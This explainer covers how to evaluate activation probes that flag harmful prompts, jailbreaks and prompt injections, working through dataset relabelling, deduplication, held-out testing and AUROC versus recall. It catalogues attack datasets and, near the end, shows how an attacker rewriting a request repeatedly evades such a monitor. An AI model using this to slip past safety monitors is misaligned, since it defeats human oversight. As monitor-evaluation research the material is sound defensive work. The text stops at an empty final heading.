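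In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested prompt-only probes on seven datasets, including BeaverTails. When they held BeaverTails out, their five main methods had average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77. On XSTest, where the labels describe the prompts, the range was 0.975 to 0.996. BeaverTails labels depend on the answer, which could explain part of the gap, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

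### Three remedies for answer labels

One remedy is to let the probe read the answer as well. The original labels then apply unchanged and no data are lost. But the probe can no longer stop a request before the model replies, and the resulting examples are hard to combine with other datasets. HarmBench's list of behaviours has no answers, so a tester would have to generate some and label them. ToxicChat's labels describe the user's message, so a toxic message with a polite refusal is still labelled positive.

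Another option is to keep only the questions whose answers all have the same label. This removes the contradictions, but a few matching answers are weak evidence that a question always gets the same label. In the smaller version of BeaverTails, 75.3% of questions have just three answers. If a question leads to an unsafe answer 60% of the time, three answers will agree by chance with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%. With six answers, the probability is 5%. Many mixed questions will therefore pass the filter, some of them as "safe". The labels also still describe Alpaca's answers, so a harmful question that Alpaca handled well three times would be kept as a benign example.

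The remaining option is to ignore the answers and label each question again. This costs more, and the new labels reflect the judgement of whoever assigns them, but it is the only remedy that produces labels for the request itself. For a monitor of requests it is usually the best choice. The four datasets could then be converted as follows:

| Dataset | Conversion for a probe that detects harmful requests |
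|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Label each distinct question once and ignore the answers. |
| ToxicChat | Count messages with a jailbreak label as harmful and messages with neither label as benign. Check the other toxic messages, since an insult may not be a request for anything harmful. |
| HH-RLHF | Label the opening messages again. Ignore the preferences and the ratings of how well an attack worked. |
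| HarmBench | Count the standard and contextual behaviours as harmful. Decide whether copyright requests belong to the target, and drop the behaviours with images. |

### Relabelling HH-RLHF with GPT-4o

The comparisons in HH-RLHF have no harm label to convert, so a tester has to create one. McKenzie and colleagues did this for their own target, high-stakes conversations:

1. They drew a random sample of conversations.
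2. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each one from 1 to 10 and its confidence in that rating, also from 1 to 10. The instructions did not define "high-stakes" and told the model to use its prior knowledge.
3. They labelled conversations with ratings of 1 to 3 low-stakes and those with 8 to 10 high-stakes, and dropped everything from 4 to 7. They also dropped ratings with low confidence. (The paper gives the cut-off as 8 in two places and as 6 in another.)
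4. They balanced the classes, which left 2,984 test conversations, half of them high-stakes. A separate 1,028 were for development. No conversation drawn for development could enter the test set, even if the filter had removed it.

The paper's main contributors then checked 20 examples from each of its six evaluation datasets, with two people rating each example. On HH-RLHF, the raters agreed with GPT-4o 89% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. The margins of error are about 10 and 13 percentage points, so the sample is too small to show that GPT-4o is more consistent than people, but it does suggest that most of the labels are reasonable. On Aya Redteaming, a set of harmful prompts that often depend on cultural knowledge, the figures were lower, at 75% and 58%.

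GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe can score well by learning GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement with human raters does not rule this out. A tester can reduce this risk by having a different model, or people, label the test set.

The new labels also can't simply be merged with HarmBench's, because medical questions can be high-stakes without being harmful requests, and HarmBench treats a request for the text of a copyrighted novel as harmful even though it isn't high-stakes. The same procedure would work for harmful requests if the instructions to the labelling model defined them.

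### What is lost when hard cases are dropped

Dropping ambiguous conversations makes the remaining labels more reliable, which helps most when measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Most errors on the test set are then real mistakes by the probe and worth studying.

However, the ambiguous cases are often the ones a monitor gets wrong. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 conversations are clear and 300 are ambiguous, and that a probe is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 95% after filtering, but 86% on all 1,000 conversations. Users will still send ambiguous conversations to a deployed monitor, so the filtered result overestimates how accurate it would be. Balancing the classes is less of a problem, because none of the three main measures depends on the share of harmful examples.

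A good compromise is to keep the dropped cases as a second test set. Several people can label each one, and the tester can report how the probe's scores compare with the share of labellers who called each case harmful.

### Adding benign prompts

HarmBench has no benign prompts, so unless some are added, we can use it to measure a probe's recall but not its AUROC. Recall alone means little, because a probe that flags every prompt has 100% recall. Fomin measured 43% recall on HarmBench at a threshold of 0.5. To judge that result, we also need to know how many benign prompts the probe flags at the same threshold.

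That number varies greatly with the choice of benign prompts. Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, but 17.4% of emails from the American energy company Enron. Neither dataset was used in training. Pairing the HarmBench result with Dolly instead of the Enron emails would therefore make the probe seem to produce almost no false alarms.

Easy benign prompts inflate AUROC, because the AUROC against a mixed pool of benign prompts is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their size. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.99 against recipes and homework questions, and 0.75 against harmless questions about crime and weapons. If 90% of the pool is easy, the overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.97. If half of it is easy, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.87 on the same harmful prompts.

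Datasets are hard to compare when each has its own benign prompts, or none, so David and Fomin used one shared benign pool in *Prompted to Discriminate*. The pool contains up to 2,000 prompts from each of four collections of ordinary chat messages and instructions. Only four of the nine datasets with harmful prompts also have benign ones, but the shared pool let them compute an AUROC for all nine.

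Using all nine datasets also changed a conclusion. David and Fomin tested whether adding an instruction to the end of a prompt makes harm easier to detect. On the four mixed datasets, just asking the model to read the message carefully seemed to raise AUROC for Qwen3.5-9B by 2.4 percentage points. With the shared pool and nine datasets, the gain was 0.8 points and could easily have been due to chance.

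A shared pool removes one source of variation, but each held-out dataset is still scored by a differently trained probe, and the probes' scores are not on exactly the same scale. David and Fomin therefore trust changes in AUROC more than its absolute level. Using ordinary chat as the pool also doesn't show whether the probe can tell a harmful request from a harmless one that sounds similar.

A better pool would include some difficult prompts, such as the safe half of XSTest and the ToxicChat messages that people judged non-toxic. Bajwa and Poesio did something similar when testing for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In 29% of their negative examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that only detects agreement misclassifies them. Whatever the mixture, it helps to report AUROC for each part of the pool as well as the whole.

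### Removing duplicates

Prompts can repeat across datasets as well as within one, so training prompts can leak into the test set. Fomin compared texts and activations in a collection of 18 datasets and found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were benign, mostly common instructions and email headers shared by several benign datasets.

Holding out whole datasets, which Fomin says eliminates this kind of leak, does so only for copies within one dataset. If two benign datasets share a prompt and a tester holds out only one of them, the copy in the other is still in the training data. Such duplicates can make the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

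Fomin's collection included HarmBench but not BeaverTails, ToxicChat or HH-RLHF, so the audit doesn't cover the questions that BeaverTails took from HH-RLHF's red-team conversations. A tester who uses both datasets has to look for these duplicates separately. The simplest method is to ignore capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces and then search for identical texts. When a prompt is in both training and test data, deleting the training copy is better because it keeps the test set the same for every probe. If the copies have different labels, someone has to decide which label is right.

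Paraphrases are harder to find. HarmBench's standard behaviours were modelled partly on AdvBench, so the two lists may contain the same request in different words. Mazeika and colleagues' rules for HarmBench forbid tuning a defence on behaviours "semantically identical" to those in the test set. To find paraphrases, a tester can embed each prompt with a text-embedding model, sort pairs by similarity and read the most similar ones.

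Automatically deleting every similar pair would remove some of the most useful test examples. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have similar wording, but only the second is harmful. Such pairs should stay in the data, on the same side of the split.

### One prompt format

A chat model receives each message inside a template, fixed markup that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. All datasets should use the same template, because otherwise a probe can distinguish them by their format.

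Every example in Mosscap, a dataset in Fomin's benchmark, is an attempt to make a model reveal a secret password, and every example has the same system prompt about the password. A probe could learn to treat that system prompt as the sign of an attack. To prevent this, a tester can put the same system prompt before some harmless messages. HarmBench's contextual behaviours also need their accompanying text, since "write her an email" means little without the person's profile.

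The probe should also use the activation from the same token position in every dataset. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B had 43% recall at the final token of the user's message and 65% at the final token of the template, a few positions later. On LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions for an AI assistant, the same change reduced recall from 71% to 29%. Choosing the better position for each dataset after seeing these results is tuning on the test data.

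Template tokens can dilute the signal in mean-pooled activations. Bajwa and Poesio excluded them because they are identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

### Splitting by group

After these steps, the data will still contain related examples. A grouped split keeps each group of related examples on the same side of the split. In BeaverTails, a group is a question with all its answers. In HH-RLHF, it is a conversation with all the comparisons made during it. Prompts written from the same template also belong together.

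Sim and Park used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. They grouped the splits so that each XSTest pair of safe and unsafe prompts stayed on the same side, as did other prompts that shared a template. They also stratified the splits so that each side had about the same proportion of every dataset and label.

A group can include examples from more than one dataset. If a BeaverTails question came from an HH-RLHF conversation, the question, its answers and the whole conversation form one group. Fomin merged Mosscap with Gandalf, a small dataset with the same system prompt and aim, so that one was never in the training set while the other was in the test set. The tester should define the groups before dropping ambiguous cases or balancing the classes, because those steps can remove an example that links two others.

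### Matching categories

To compare results by type of harm, or to hold out one type everywhere, the datasets need common categories. Going by their names and examples, some of the BeaverTails and HarmBench categories could be matched like this:

| BeaverTails | Closest in HarmBench | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, weapons and banned substances | Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | Questions about guns fit only the BeaverTails category. |
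| Financial crime, property crime and theft | Illegal activities | Theft by hacking fits better under cybercrime. |
| Privacy violation | Cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion | Publishing someone's address needs no hacking and may be harassment. |
| Hate speech and offensive language | Harassment and bullying | A slur against a group is not necessarily an attack on a particular person. |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | Misinformation | A false claim about an election fits HarmBench's category but not this one. |
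| Violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement | Illegal activities or general harm | The category also covers detailed instructions for crimes without physical force. |
| None | Copyright violations | BeaverTails has no similar category. |

The request to get free books by hacking an online shop could be labelled differently in each dataset. In BeaverTails, where categories overlap, an exchange about it could count as theft, privacy violation or both. HarmBench gives each behaviour one topic, which here would probably be cybercrime. If a tester removes "theft" from BeaverTails and "illegal activities" from HarmBench to create an unseen category, hacking requests could remain in the training data under other labels.

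BeaverTails categories also depend on Alpaca's answers, so converting the category names doesn't produce correct categories for the questions.

Assigning categories to individual prompts is safer. A tester can define a few broad groups, such as weapons and drugs, hacking, other crime, and abuse of people, and allow a prompt to belong to more than one. To hold out a group, the tester removes all of its prompts from the training data, including those that also belong to other groups. Copyright requests should have their own group, because BeaverTails has no examples of them and averaging them with other harms would hide how a probe trained on BeaverTails handles an unseen category.

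## Choose what to hold out: random examples, whole datasets or whole categories

After relabelling the data and removing duplicates, a tester has to decide which examples to keep out of training. A high score means something different in each of the four main ways of doing this.

| Design | Training data | Test data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Most examples from every dataset | The other examples from the same datasets | Does the probe work on more data from the same sources? |
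| One dataset to another | One dataset | A different dataset | Does what the probe learned from this source carry over to that one? |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | All datasets but one | The remaining dataset, with each taking a turn | Does a probe with varied training data work on a new source? |
| Leave-one-category-out | All categories of harm or attack but one | The remaining category, with each taking a turn | Does the probe detect a kind of harm it has no examples of? |

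A random split is still worth running because the probe's score on it is the baseline for the other three designs. If the probe fails on this split, the cause is probably bad labels or a bug.

Training on one dataset and testing on another is the easiest way to test a probe on a new source. Four datasets give 12 such tests, because training on BeaverTails and testing on ToxicChat is a different test from the reverse. But a low score is hard to interpret, since a single dataset is narrow and more varied training data might raise the score.

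*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes on a dataset of harmful questions sorted by category, then tested them on HarmBench and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For probes on the residual stream, accuracy was high on GSM8K but mostly low on HarmBench. A probe that labels nearly everything harmless would produce the same pattern, so the accuracy on GSM8K is no evidence that these probes generalise.

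Leave-one-dataset-out testing is closer to real use, because a developer trains the probe on all the available data and then deploys it on inputs from somewhere else.

### Leave-one-dataset-out step by step

Before starting, set aside a pool of benign prompts that no probe will train on. Then:

1. Hold out one dataset. Nothing in it may influence any decision before step 6.
2. Set aside about a fifth of each remaining dataset for validation, keeping related examples together.
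3. Try each combination of layer and regularisation strength (the size of the penalty that keeps the weights small). For each one, leave out the remaining datasets in turn, train a probe on the others and measure its AUROC on the one left out. If that dataset has only harmful or only benign examples, take the missing class from the validation examples.
4. Choose the combination with the best average AUROC and use it to train a final probe on all the remaining datasets, without the validation examples.
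5. Set the threshold on the validation examples, for instance so that the probe flags 1% of the benign ones.
6. Score the held-out dataset and the benign pool with this probe, once. Record AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate.
7. Go back to step 1 with the next dataset.

This requires training many probes, but each takes little computing time because the language model processes each prompt only once. Suppose there are seven datasets, eight candidate layers and three regularisation strengths. A probe trained without datasets A and B can be used when either is the test set, so step 3 needs one probe for each of the 21 pairs of datasets and each of the 24 combinations of layer and regularisation strength. That makes 504 logistic regressions, plus seven final ones.

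Different rounds may end up with different layers, which is fine because the test measures how well the whole recipe works on a new source. The developer would then apply the same recipe to all the datasets to produce the probe for deployment.

### Choosing settings without the test data

Steps 3 to 5 use only the training datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing settings for image classifiers that have to work on a new kind of image:

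- Choose the settings that do best on a random sample of the training datasets. This assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- Leave out each training dataset in turn, as in step 3. This assumes that the new dataset differs from the training datasets in roughly the way they differ from each other.
- Choose the settings that do best on data from the test dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

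*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) adds the option of reserving one whole dataset just for choosing settings. It also cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in misleading colours. Most of the gains from special training methods on that dataset vanished when researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings.

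The effect can be large for probes too. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama-3.1-8B. On BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, accuracy was 63% at the last layer but 14% six layers earlier. Average accuracy over all the held-out datasets was 80.6% with the last layer and the final token of the user's message. Picking the best of the seven combinations for each dataset after seeing the results would raise the average to 85.8% without improving any probe.

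Sim and Park followed the rule when they held out each of their seven datasets in turn. For their single-layer baseline, they chose the layer using only the other six.

### Fomin's experiment

Fomin compared random splits with leave-one-dataset-out on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Fomin labels 47% of the prompts malicious, a class that includes jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack an AI system, often hidden in a document or email), as well as harmful requests. Merging Mosscap with Gandalf left 17 datasets to hold out.

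The probe was a logistic regression on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the final token of the user's message. For the random splits, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the prompts at random into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until every part had been the test set.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, so it ranked a malicious prompt below a benign one in 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. AUROC was lower by 8.4 percentage points in the second test for this model, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four had an AUROC of at least 0.996 in cross-validation, so those scores did not show which probes would do worse on new datasets.

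Fomin used the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B as a default, but for the other models chose the layer with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. This breaks the rule about test data. The effect is probably small, because the same layer had to work for all the datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test datasets because it is harder to fit settings to many than to one. Any effect would tend to make the gaps look too small.

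Accuracy varied far more between individual datasets than you would expect from the overall figure. The table shows accuracy on each dataset when it was held out, using Llama-3.1-8B and a threshold of 0.5. For an all-malicious dataset, accuracy equals recall, and for an all-benign one it equals 100% minus the false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
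| SafeGuard | Prompt injections and benign prompts | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks, some benign prompts | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and benign prompts | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and benign prompts | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and benign prompts | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
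| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
| Mosscap (with Gandalf) | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Emails with hidden instructions | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
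| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |
| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering tasks | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied user prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| Enron | Business emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. HarmBench's 100 copyright requests may explain part of the difference, but even if the probe missed all of them, it would have caught only 57% of the rest.

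The threshold may also be too high for HarmBench. *Prompted to Discriminate* mainly uses AUROC, which needs no threshold, and reports 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.98 on AdvBench for a similar probe on the same model. HarmBench is therefore also harder to rank, though an AUROC of 0.81 sounds less alarming than a recall of 43%.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a direct comparison. On Jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other examples from the dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On SafeGuard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. (The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it, so small differences mean little.)

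The results also depend on the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, but the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Why single-class datasets reward recognising the source

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. These 11 datasets hold 61% of the prompts. In a random split, a probe can label all of those prompts correctly just by identifying which dataset each came from.

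Such a probe can also score well on the mixed datasets, because some are very unbalanced. If it labels every BIPIA prompt malicious, for example, it is right 95% of the time. A probe that recognised every source and always gave that source's more common label would be about 90% accurate on the whole collection without detecting malice. Recognising the source is also easy, since a classifier that Fomin trained to name the dataset was right for 96.6% of prompts.

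When a dataset is held out, recognising it no longer helps the probe, because the probe hasn't learned which label goes with it. Resemblance to a training dataset can also cause errors. With Enron held out, many of the emails left in the training data contain attacks, which may be why the probe flagged 17% of Enron's harmless emails.

Single-class datasets are only part of the explanation. Fomin also looked at the mixed datasets alone, leaving out BIPIA because it is nearly all malicious. Accuracy on the remaining five was still 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out than in cross-validation.

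### Holding out a whole category

Leave-one-dataset-out still lets the probe train on other datasets with the same kind of attack. For example, when AdvBench is the test set, HarmBench is in the training data, and vice versa. Fomin therefore also held out whole categories, each containing several datasets.

| Category held out | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
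|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on harmful requests fell by 26.5 points when both HarmBench and AdvBench were missing from training, though the per-dataset table implies a starting point of 69.9%, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The two datasets are close together in activation space, and training on either one seems to have given the probe much of what it needed to classify the other. The training data included only 400 prompts from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, so a small amount of closely related data can make a large difference.

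Average accuracy on the other kinds of attack barely changed, but it rose on some datasets and fell on others. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing from training, which suggests that training on a related dataset can hurt. The false-positive rate on benign prompts rose from 5.8% to 9.5%, because the only benign examples left in training were in the mixed datasets.

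Fomin's categories are groups of datasets, so they mostly describe the form of an attack. A jailbreak in WildJailbreak may ask how to make a toxin, so the probe can still learn about toxins when AdvBench and HarmBench are held out.

Testing whether a probe detects harmful content on an unfamiliar topic, such as weapons, requires removing all prompts about that topic from training, including harmless ones such as questions about gun laws. If the harmless prompts stayed, the probe would train on many benign prompts about weapons and no harmful ones, and could learn to associate weapons with harmlessness.

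If a probe is trained without weapons prompts, testing it on weapons prompts from BeaverTails, with the rest of BeaverTails in training, changes the topic but keeps the source. Testing it on weapons prompts from HarmBench, with all of HarmBench held out, changes both. Comparing these results with an ordinary leave-one-dataset-out test shows whether the probe has more trouble with new topics or new sources.

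### Pooled and per-dataset AUROC

Fomin's 0.912 is a pooled AUROC, computed from the combined predictions for all 17 held-out datasets. A different probe scores each dataset, so the calculation often compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another. That comparison is only fair if the probes' scores are on the same scale.

Here is an invented example with two held-out datasets:

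| | Malicious prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, scored by probe 1 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Dataset B, scored by probe 2 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.7 |

Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, so both per-dataset AUROCs are 1. In the pooled list, the malicious prompts from A score below the benign prompts from B. Only 12 of the 16 pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt are in the right order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

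One cause of mismatched scales is that the share of malicious prompts in training changes with the held-out dataset. In Fomin's collection, holding out Mosscap lowers this share from 47% to 41%, and holding out Enron raises it to 52%. Without a correction, these changes would lower the scores of Mosscap's attacks and raise those of Enron's harmless emails, and both errors would reduce the pooled AUROC. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) warns that this effect can heavily distort results from pooled predictions. Fomin gives both classes equal total weight in training, which largely removes this cause but not the other differences between probes.

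*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling strongly underestimates AUROC in experiments on synthetic and real data. Averaging the per-dataset values avoids this bias, but the average can vary a lot by chance when the datasets are small.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested five kinds of probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, holding out each of 29 datasets in turn. Only seven datasets contain both classes, so they computed both versions of AUROC on those.

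| Probe | Average of per-dataset AUROCs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, final token of the user's message | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 |

The attention probe has the best average performance, but the linear probe on the last 16 tokens performs best when the scores are pooled. Pooling lowers the small neural network's performance by almost ten points. David and colleagues conclude that the network still ranks prompts well within a dataset, but that its scores from different rounds are not comparable.

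Some of Fomin's 8.4-point gap may come from pooling scores that are on different scales. In cross-validation, the five probes train on almost the same data, so their scores should be on nearly the same scale and pooling should do little damage. In leave-one-dataset-out, the training data differ more from round to round, so the scales may differ more too. Mismatched scales can't explain the whole gap, because the per-dataset AUROC, which involves only one probe, was just 0.655 on BIPIA, compared with 0.994 on SafeGuard.

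Even with scores on a common scale, pooled and average results can differ because they weight the data differently. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy on a test set of 10 cases and 80% on one of 90. The average of the two is 85%, but the pooled accuracy is 81%. The pooled figure is the expected accuracy on a randomly chosen case, while the average is the expected accuracy on a randomly chosen test set. The average over datasets is usually more relevant for a probe that will be used on data from an unfamiliar source, as long as the individual results are reported with it.

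The shared benign pool in the procedure above also avoids mismatched scales, because the same probe scores a dataset's harmful prompts and the pool. But AUROC doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold, so a report also needs recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold from step 5.

### Objections to leave-one-dataset-out

The average accuracy depends largely on which datasets are included. In Fomin's table, the unweighted average is 80.6% over all 17 datasets but 75.2% without the five benign ones. Adding more datasets of ordinary instructions, which are easy to classify, would raise it again. Fomin acknowledges that the result can be too optimistic or too pessimistic if the datasets don't represent what users send. A leave-one-dataset-out average therefore predicts accuracy in deployment poorly. It is more useful for comparing probes on the same datasets and for finding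 datasets on which a probe fails.

Related datasets can make the test too easy. Sim and Park's collection includes both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which come from the same group at Peking University and have similar labels. When they held out one, the other stayed in the training data. Their five main methods had average AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.91 on PKU-SafeRLHF but did much worse on BeaverTails, so training on a related dataset doesn't guarantee a high score. Without a run that leaves out both, we can't tell how much each helped with the other. The fall in scores on AdvBench and HarmBench shows that related datasets can have a large effect.

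The remedy is to hold out related datasets together. BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, which share questions, belong in one group, along with PKU-SafeRLHF if the tester uses it. BeaverTails, ToxicChat, HH-RLHF and HarmBench then give three rounds instead of four. If the tester adds AdvBench, it belongs in the same group as HarmBench.

None of these designs measures resistance to deliberate evasion. The prompts in a dataset are fixed, whereas an attacker can rewrite a request until it gets past the probe. Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful requests. If each version of a request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten versions would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. Fomin recommends also testing with active attackers, because a probe that does equally well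 on familiar and new datasets may still be easy to evade.

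## What probes score on datasets they have not seen

Probe scores on unseen datasets vary widely. In one test with nine language models, a single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.975 on XSTest but only about 0.75 on BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Results for HH-RLHF and HarmBench come from other studies, which used different training data and labels.

### BeaverTails, ToxicChat and five other datasets

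Sim and Park tested probes on chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They held out each of seven datasets in turn, trained the probes on the other six and measured AUROC on the held-out dataset. Every probe used activations from the last token of the prompt.

The simplest probe was a logistic regression on one layer. Four other methods combined all the layers:

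- Class means: score the prompt along the class-mean direction at each layer, then combine the scores with a logistic regression.
- Fitted boundaries: do the same, but get each layer's score from a logistic regression.
- Layer changes: feed the differences between successive layers into a small neural network.
- Geometry-Lite: compute three scores at each layer, based on the class averages, the most similar training prompts and a fitted boundary. Then summarise how the scores develop across the layers in 39 numbers and classify those.

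The table shows AUROC averaged over the nine models. JBB-Behaviors and DoNotAnswer are two further collections of risky prompts.

| Held-out dataset | Best single layer | Best multi-layer result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.996 | Geometry-Lite |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.974 | Geometry-Lite |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | Class means |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.990 | Geometry-Lite |
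| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.937 | Class means |
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.767 | Fitted boundaries |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | Class means |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.898 | Geometry-Lite |

The last row gives the mean for the one method that did best overall, because nobody could have known the best method for each row in advance.

Using all the layers helps a lot on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat but hardly at all on BeaverTails, where a larger model doesn't help much either. The highest AUROC on BeaverTails across all nine models and five methods was 0.794. On ToxicChat, AUROC ranged from 0.700 to 0.913, and both extremes came from Qwen3-8B.

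The single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.941 in the in-distribution test and a mean AUROC of 0.842 on held-out datasets. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is pooled over all seven datasets, whereas each held-out result compares prompts from a single dataset. With pooled data, a probe can rank some pairs of prompts correctly by recognising which dataset each came from.

A somewhat fairer comparison uses only BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Sim and Park designated as their hard subset before comparing methods. On these three, the single-layer probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.868 when trained on other examples from them, and an average of 0.79 when each was held out. The fall is smaller but starts from a lower level, as these datasets are difficult for probes even when the training data includes examples from them.

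### Recall at low false-positive rates

Recall on the hard datasets is much worse than the AUROCs suggest. This table shows recall for Geometry-Lite, averaged over the nine models.

| False-positive rate | All seven datasets, in-distribution | Hard subset, in-distribution | Hard subset, each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| 3% | 64% | 38% | 20% |
| 5% | 75% | 48% | 29% |

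When the hard datasets were held out, Geometry-Lite had an average AUROC of 0.82 but caught only one in ten harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of its success in ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones was therefore of little use to a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

The 1% figures are also imprecise because the hard subset had only about 400 test prompts per run. If half of them were benign, a 1% limit allowed two false alarms, so one badly ranked prompt could change recall considerably.

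Recall in practice could be lower still, because these figures are calculated at a threshold that gives exactly the stated false-positive rate on the test data. A developer has to set the threshold before seeing data from the new source. In Fomin's experiment, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another, so a threshold that works well on one source may work badly on another.

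### HH-RLHF

McKenzie and colleagues report better results on new data. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations on synthetic text, then tested them on HH-RLHF and five other datasets: medical records, doctor-patient conversations, mental health texts, conversations in which a model uses software tools, and Aya Redteaming. Probes using activations from Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

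At a 1% false-positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither the probes nor most of the monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% acceptable for a first filter, and recall is much higher at those rates.

This test is easier than Sim and Park's because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped the ambiguous conversations. HH-RLHF was also not strictly held out, because they chose attention pooling using development examples from four of the six datasets, including this one. The other two, Aya Redteaming and the mental health dataset, were not used in development. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every monitor except the one based on Llama-3.3-70B. On the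 mental health texts, the attention probe did worse than all the monitors, and the researchers don't know why.

Bajwa and Poesio got much lower scores than McKenzie and colleagues on the same 2,984 HH-RLHF conversations, with the same labels. They trained five Llama-3.1-8B probes on a sample of McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic data. The probes' AUROC was 0.885 to 0.996 on new synthetic examples but 0.686 to 0.774 on HH-RLHF. Their attention probe scored 0.755 on HH-RLHF, while they report about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe.

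Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the size of the language model explains the difference. However, they cite McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, in which the mean AUROC over the six datasets was 0.887 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 with a 70-billion-parameter one. That gain of three points is much smaller than the twenty-point gap, so something else must contribute unless size matters far more for HH-RLHF than for the other datasets. The two teams also used different layers and amounts of training data, and Bajwa and Poesio left out the template tokens when pooling.

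### HarmBench

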